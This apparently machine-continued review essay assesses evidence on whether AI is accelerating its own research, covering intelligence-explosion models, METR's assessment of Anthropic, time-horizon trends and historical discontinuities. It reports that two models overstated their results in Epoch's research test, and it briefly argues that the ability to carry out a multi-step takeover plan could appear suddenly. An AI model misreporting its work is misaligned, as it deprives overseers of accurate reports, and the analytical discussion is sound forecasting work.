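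An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and the range of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks sooner, but progress is still limited by how fast people finish theirs. If only the range of tasks grows, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more of them.

Tadepalli estimated the returns for capability and efficiency separately, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. His estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure is close to 1 because AI was becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the leading laboratories' staff grew about 2.4 times. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of simulations. That share depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not a probability. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per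 cent of simulations, and better data on it would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on everything else combined.

The high figure for capability is somewhat doubtful. Tadepalli derived it from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. If some short tasks, such as deciding which result to believe, stay difficult for AI, the need for human work will slow research for longer than the model implies.

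Extra AI copies may also help less than extra people. Wu and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, but if it is typical, λ is lower for AI than the human data suggest.

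### Whether research needs more chips

Testing an idea in AI research usually requires training a model. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, the researchers may just have to wait to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, clever planning can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Forethought assumed a value of 1.

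In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well computing power and staff substitute for each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, pay and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory buys much more computing power per employee when chips get cheaper relative to salaries, the two are probably good substitutes.

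Two analyses of the same data gave opposite answers. The first counted raw computing power and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave room for a software explosion. The second counted the experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest model. It estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

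The answers differ because models grew so quickly. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries and laboratories bought far more of it, which made it look as if chips were replacing people. But the largest models grew even faster than chips got cheaper, so the cost of one full-sized experiment rose faster than salaries. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them.

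Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

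If small models are a poor guide to large ones, AI researchers will have to run full-sized experiments and will need more chips as models grow. But Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If AI gets better at this, the same chips will support more useful experiments every year. Improving these predictions is partly a matter of research taste, which the AI Futures Project's forecasts also depend on.

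### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Past progress in algorithms may also have depended on growth in computing power. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by removing modern features from small models and measuring how much more computation the models then needed. The features they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Published estimates for other improvements contributed a further factor of less than ten.

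Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help large models much more than small ones. The biggest was the move from an older kind of network, which reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about one-eighth of the older network's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. This move and a better balance between model size and training data together explained 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

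If algorithms improve mainly because computers get bigger, progress should slow sharply when the number of chips stops growing. Forethought cut its estimate of returns from 3 to 1.7 for this reason, and these results suggest the cut may have been too small. However, the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

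The best reply is that developers found algorithms that use more chips because those were the ones they looked for. Chips were getting more plentiful every year, so developers had little reason to look for other kinds. Wu and colleagues suggest that an AI with a fixed number of chips would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This could keep an intelligence explosion going, but there is no record of how fast such a search would progress, because the leading companies have never had to rely on one.

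### Trials and training runs

In November 2026 Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argued that even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of physical experiments. His paper *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* models intelligence as the ability to choose which idea to test next, an ability that has no effect on how long the test takes.

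Luuk compares an agent that picks the best available idea 90 per cent of the time with one that does so 10 per cent of the time. Both choose at random otherwise. When good ideas are very rare, the better agent finds them up to nine times as often, but when half of all ideas are good, it finds them only about 1.7 times as often. In his simulations, physical tests took 100 times as long as digital ones. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

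The ninefold limit depends on the numbers Luuk assigned to the two agents. If people pick the best idea only 1 per cent of the time, the limit is ninetyfold. A more intelligent agent might also design quicker tests, run thousands of them at once, or replace some of them with calculation, as AlphaFold 2 did for many measurements of protein structure. But AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory results, which supports Luuk's point that somebody has to do the experiments first.

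Luuk's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent new weapons or factories within days. It is a much weaker objection to an explosion in AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers, and he accepts that the limit largely does not apply to digital work.

Training runs can take three months or more, which could slow AI research. Developers can shorten them by using some of their efficiency gains to train faster, or avoid them by improving an existing model. When Forethought's simulation put part of each efficiency gain toward faster training, the forecasts barely changed. The simulation assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter as progress speeds up. If they have a minimum length, growth would accelerate for a while and then settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate than today's, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

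Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much such a delay limits the feedback. If each gain in AI's research ability leads to a gain 1.2 times as large in the next generation, and a generation takes three months, the original gain can at most roughly double in a year, however much money and computing power developers add. Burtsev also shows that progress can be fast even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because people and chips are plentiful.

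### Acceleration that depends on sharing

Most of these models describe a single developer, or treat the whole industry as one. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can sustain an acceleration together when none of them could do so alone. Suppose an improvement worth 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further improvement worth 0.7 at the same laboratory. It also leads to one worth 0.4 at the other, through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory reaches the threshold of 1 alone, but the two together exceed it, because each improvement leads to further improvements worth 1.1 in total.

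If one laboratory stops sharing, it still benefits from its rival's work, but its own discoveries no longer help the rival produce more for it to use. The feedback at each laboratory then falls to 0.7, and the acceleration fades for both. A developer that hopes to win by keeping its research secret therefore needs feedback strong enough to sustain the acceleration inside one company, which is a harder condition to meet than the one most of the estimates address.

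## What has been measured inside AI laboratories

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and outsiders have found this hard to measure. In an experiment from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower. It started a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the new data. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the people who benefit most probably stayed away. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

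AI companies have better data because they can see what their own staff and unreleased models do. They also choose how much of that data to publish.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains previously unpublished figures on how much AI speeds up the company's own work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures lines of code and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 people, staff reported a fourfold gain, but Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

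Such polls are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little information about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

Anthropic also tests its models directly. In one test, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

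In another test, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

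Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models to suggest a better next step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because the test included only cases where the researcher had gone wrong, 64 per cent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A separate copy of Claude also graded the suggestions. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either number, because both models were given the same test.

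### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic then let METR examine its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

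The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
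| Estimate that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The data alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration.

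The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including their models distorts the comparison. METR did not settle which is right. After weighing all the evidence, including some it could not publish, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

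The result depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. However, dprkay (2026), a forum user, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old pace also fits well. dprkay suspects that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

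### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

The interviews suggest how AI could have such an effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried many more. Another, however, thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR also learned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026)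 reports, though, that researchers had seen "signs of life".

Anthropic's faster progress may have come from catching up with a training technique that OpenAI already had, rather than from AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants with that acceleration, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later.

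If this is right, Anthropic's pace should level off at about twice the old rate. If AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, unless harder problems cancel out the gain. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which is happening. The strongest evidence for METR's 80 per cent figure may be in the material that Anthropic removed.

### What the public cannot check

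Anthropic was allowed to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training, forecasts for a future model, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic's pace changed, because the change also appears in Epoch's index of public models, but they cannot check why it happened or whether it is likely to continue. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be its most important conclusion for takeoff speed, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making its models more capable.

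Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. The stated reason is plausible, since a list of techniques that doubled one laboratory's pace would be very valuable to the others. But it is also a reason to expect less public evidence as the acceleration grows.

Anthropic's August risk report had a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models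 was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A doubling of overall progress may require a much larger change in the speed of researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She reasons as follows:

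1. AI improves through more training computation and through better algorithms. Training computation has not been growing faster than before, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If they used to supply half of all progress, they now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. With an unchanged supply of chips, research output then rises only with the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast therefore require four to nine times as much labour.
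3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more every month just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about ten times, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less.

She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Having ten times as many employees would achieve less, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much useful work as one person.

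The second step gives very different answers when one assumption changes:

| Assumption | Labour speed-up needed, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|
| Progress doubles, algorithms used to supply half of it, and labour and experiments matter equally | 9 times |
| AI causes only 80 per cent of the extra progress | 7 times |
| Progress is 1.4 times as fast, as in the estimate with all developers | 3 times |
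| Algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress | 6 times |
| Labour matters twice as much as experiments | 5 times |
| Labour matters half as much as experiments | 27 times |

Cotra's method also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. The method may fail altogether if labour and chips are poor substitutes. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and chips, even unlimited labour could only double research output, so it could not make algorithms improve three times as fast. AI would then have to help in some other way, such as getting more information from each experiment.

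The third step can matter as much as the second. Suppose that staff and computing power for experiments each normally grow 2.4-fold a year, and that algorithms have been improving 2.5 times as fast as usual for two months. That amounts to five months of normal progress, so research is as hard as it would normally have become three months later, when the laboratory would have had about 25 per cent more of both staff and chips. To make up for both shortages, the labour speed-up has to rise from about 6 to about 10. It would have to reach 15 after four months and more than 80 after a year. Nobody at Anthropic reports a speed-up close to 80. Either ideas get harder to find more slowly than this example assumes, or, as METR also believes, AI was not driving the whole acceleration from the start.

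In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement with the figure of ten striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions. Even with such a speedup, a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still wait a week for the result.

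Cotra inferred the figure of ten from the doubling, so it cannot be used as evidence that the doubling happened. It does make the doubling look more serious. By the rule Kokotajlo used in August, if engineers were already ten times as fast in November, AI would be able to replace them only a little over five months later.

Cotra further argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR's main estimate shows only a change from one steady pace to a faster one, and Wu and colleagues' estimates leave open whether the feedback is strong enough for compounding. Cotra's calculation shows how much help from AI the observed pace may already require, but it doesn't establish that this help will keep growing.

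### Tests of AI working alone

AI achieves much less when it has to do research without help. OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish real research tasks that staff give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

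These figures are far below what forecasters had expected from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with an extrapolation of METR's time horizons, which put the best AI at 26.7 hours for an 80 per cent success rate on 1 September. That is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, and 177 times his estimate of about 9 minutes for Google's.

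Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to real work, but an 80 per cent threshold may exaggerate the gap between the two. One of the objections he lists suggests that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 15 per cent of tasks fail because of a missing file or a bad idea, an agent has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Its measured horizon could then be a few minutes even if it handled most long tasks well.

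Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so their results reveal little about their ability to invent one.

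In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering but failed at the research. The human researchers judged the finished work and rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate.

### How both kinds of evidence can hold

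METR measured what people and AI achieve together, while the direct tests measured AI on its own. An agent that fails at half its tasks can still save its user a great deal of time, depending on what happens after a failure. Suppose a researcher gives an agent many three-hour tasks, spends five minutes checking each result, and finds that 46 per cent are right:

| What the researcher does with the failures | Average human time per task | Speed-up |
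|---|---|---|
| Repairs each one in 25 minutes | 18.5 minutes | almost 10 times |
| Starts again and does the work by hand | 102 minutes | 1.8 times |

OpenAI's success rate is therefore compatible with Cotra's tenfold speed-up and with a much smaller one. To tell these apart, a company would have to record how long its staff spend fixing the agent's work and how often they miss its mistakes, since an undetected error in an experiment could waste far more time than the agent saved.

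How much AI speeds up research also depends on the kind of progress needed. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through brilliant new ideas, and that most of the work is making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that work, so it could speed up a laboratory while still failing Epoch's test. But Gundlach and colleagues found that a few large changes, such as the Transformer, accounted for most of the past algorithmic gains they could reconstruct. If progress still depends on such changes, AI that cannot produce them will speed up research only until the smaller improvements run out, and people will then set the pace again.

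Differences between companies could explain some of the gap, since OpenAI's figures describe its own agents and METR studied Anthropic. They probably don't explain most of it, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came last in Epoch's test. Anthropic's researchers have stronger models than the public ones, but they told METR that even these could not yet handle the most important parts of training without help.

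It is less clear whether the acceleration extends beyond tasks with clear answers. The index contains tasks that a computer or another model can mark. Companies can train their models on similar tasks, so scores may rise faster than the ability to deal with vague instructions, conflicting aims or unexpected results. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's main finding significant but questions how well it applies to more complex work. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, which leaves less room to detect further gains. A separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

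The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is some evidence that AI is improving at messier work too. This figure may overstate the improvement if staff learned to choose more suitable tasks over that time, or understate it if they began to hand over harder ones. Much of AI research has a clear measure of success, such as how fast the training code runs or how well a model predicts text. AI could therefore accelerate its own development by speeding up well-specified tasks, even if it remained unreliable at most other work.

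## Whether abilities arrive in jumps, and when human-level AI is expected

Faster research inside AI laboratories need not make AI arrive suddenly, because growth can be fast without being discontinuous. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how common discontinuities are.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record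 plainly broke it.

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained at least one such jump. But the researchers had looked for technologies that people suspected had jumped, so 32 per cent is more like an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a list of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12, and assumed that a third of those would survive closer study. That leaves 8 per cent of the technologies, a figure its author thought might still be too high.

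Several of the ten events involved a threshold. One example in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they could not cross non-stop until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Nuclear weapons also depended on a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

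A jump was also often the start of a faster trend. Growth changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one sharp change coincided with a jump.

Other findings favour gradual progress in AI. Jumps were more common in single features, such as size, than in how well a product did its main job. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job contained a large jump. The two AI trends, in chess ratings and image recognition, did not contain a jump of even ten years' progress. This fits Christiano's argument that developers who aim directly at usefulness leave few large gains to be found suddenly.

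However, measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small when the trend is fast. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and about a billionfold in ten. AI Impacts would not have counted a sudden eightfold gain, but such a gain could still make a safety plan inadequate. The historical record therefore suggests that a ten-year jump in AI is unlikely, but it is a poor guide to the chance of a one-year jump.

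### The olympiad forecasts

In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for events before takeoff to which they would assign different odds. They differed on the chance that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Christiano later settled on about 8 per cent, and on 4 per cent for solving the hardest problem.

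In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems and failing on the hardest. Yudkowsky had thought this result about twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is a modest shift, since both had thought gold unlikely.

The result is better evidence about speed than about jumps. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one point below gold, so the final step was small. But those systems had needed up to three days for some problems, and people had translated the questions into formal language for them. The 2025 systems read the questions in English and finished within the contest's time limit. AI progressed faster than Christiano expected, but a slightly worse version came first, as his theory predicts.

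### How METR measures time horizons

A contest gives one result a year, whereas a time horizon can place every new model on the same scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure after finding that the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. The method has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for tasks without reliable human results.
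2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the point where the curve predicts success half the time.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

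From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, so it grew 3.3-fold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found the same doubling time for the whole period, but much faster improvement among recent models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days, or a little over four months, in 2025, and saw no very large jump in that period. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 figures, put the doubling time at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year.

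The post predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep rapidly increasing the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning for long once it took up a large share of their budgets. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

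### The newest models

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks, which had become too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and estimated the times for the rest.

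Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update in November, which included much longer tasks. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly eight times Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of December 2025, or three doublings in eleven months.

The update also included tasks that need judgement, where the trend is harder to establish. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier.

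The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a steady doubling time does not mean that AI is improving by equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth before 2025 may have come from crossing this easier range, but the growth since then cannot have, because the leading models were already past it.

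### A single jump or a steeper trend in 2026

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up with its rivals. Second, Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring later progress forward only once. Third, AI might have learned general skills that make ever longer tasks easier. Fourth, AI might be speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the first two more plausible. They imply a single jump, after which progress returns to its old pace, while the other two imply a lasting change.

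Time horizons can help to separate these readings. The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and takes a doubling time of 3.6 months as the old pace:

| Month in 2026 | Old pace throughout | Four extra months of progress in April, then the old pace | Twice the old pace from February |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 18 hours | 38 hours | 26 hours |
| June | 26 hours | 56 hours | 56 hours |
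| October | 56 hours | 120 hours | 260 hours |

In June, a jump and a steeper trend would have looked the same. By October they should have been easy to tell apart, but GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours fits the old pace better than it fits a jump or a steeper trend. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between June and October, and OpenAI's models may trail Anthropic's at this kind of work.

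The public results therefore give little support to a second industry-wide acceleration in 2026, though METR's assessment of Anthropic, which included unreleased models, found one inside that company. The case for an earlier acceleration is stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024. This was a change in the slope of the trend, which AI Impacts often found alongside jumps.

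### Why one ability can appear suddenly

Researchers disagree about whether abilities "emerge" abruptly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models could not do some tasks until they reached a certain size, then quickly became good at them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing marking. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80 per cent of the time gets the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per digit, it gets the whole answer right about 82 per cent of the time. The score for whole answers can therefore rise sharply while the underlying skill improves gradually.

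This reply explained many of the jumps, but they still matter because people often need the whole answer to be right. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A large jump on one scale can be a small step on another, so any claim that abilities do or do not jump needs to specify the scale.

Mathematics provides the clearest recent example. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A proof is either complete or it isn't, so success on this problem went from nothing to everything at once, while average scores on mathematics tests had been rising for years. Suppose a proof needs 50 difficult steps:

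| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 95% | 8% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 61% | almost 100% |

A modest gain in skill can make a model likely to succeed at a task it almost always failed before, and so can allowing it more attempts. In practice, attempts are not independent, since a model may make the same mistake every time, but repetition helps a great deal when a computer can check the result.

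A takeover plan would also have many steps that must all succeed, so the ability to carry one out could appear between one model and the next even if average scores rose smoothly. This possibility supports the assumption of sudden arrival, and smooth trend lines don't rule it out. Unlike with a proof, though, the AI could not check most of the plan without trying it.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

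If AI were already jumping ahead of people, new discoveries might be coming faster. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush counted all public discoveries, made with or without AI, to see whether progress had sped up from about January 2026.

The rise was sharpest in computer security. These are the numbers of reported weaknesses in widely used software:

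| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, to June or August | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 2.7 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 2.5 times |

Many of the newly found weaknesses were minor. Of the 15 cURL weaknesses linked to AI in the records, 12 were of low severity. In the first half of 2026, the number of weaknesses that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 per cent from the previous six months, compared with 45 per cent for all reported weaknesses. However, attacks can come months or years after a weakness is reported.

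Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. The number of combinatorics papers per month roughly doubled between January and July, though the number of important results may not have. AI had helped settle three problems from well-known lists: the Jacobian conjecture, by finding a counterexample, and two questions from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after the study and strengthens the evidence for acceleration.

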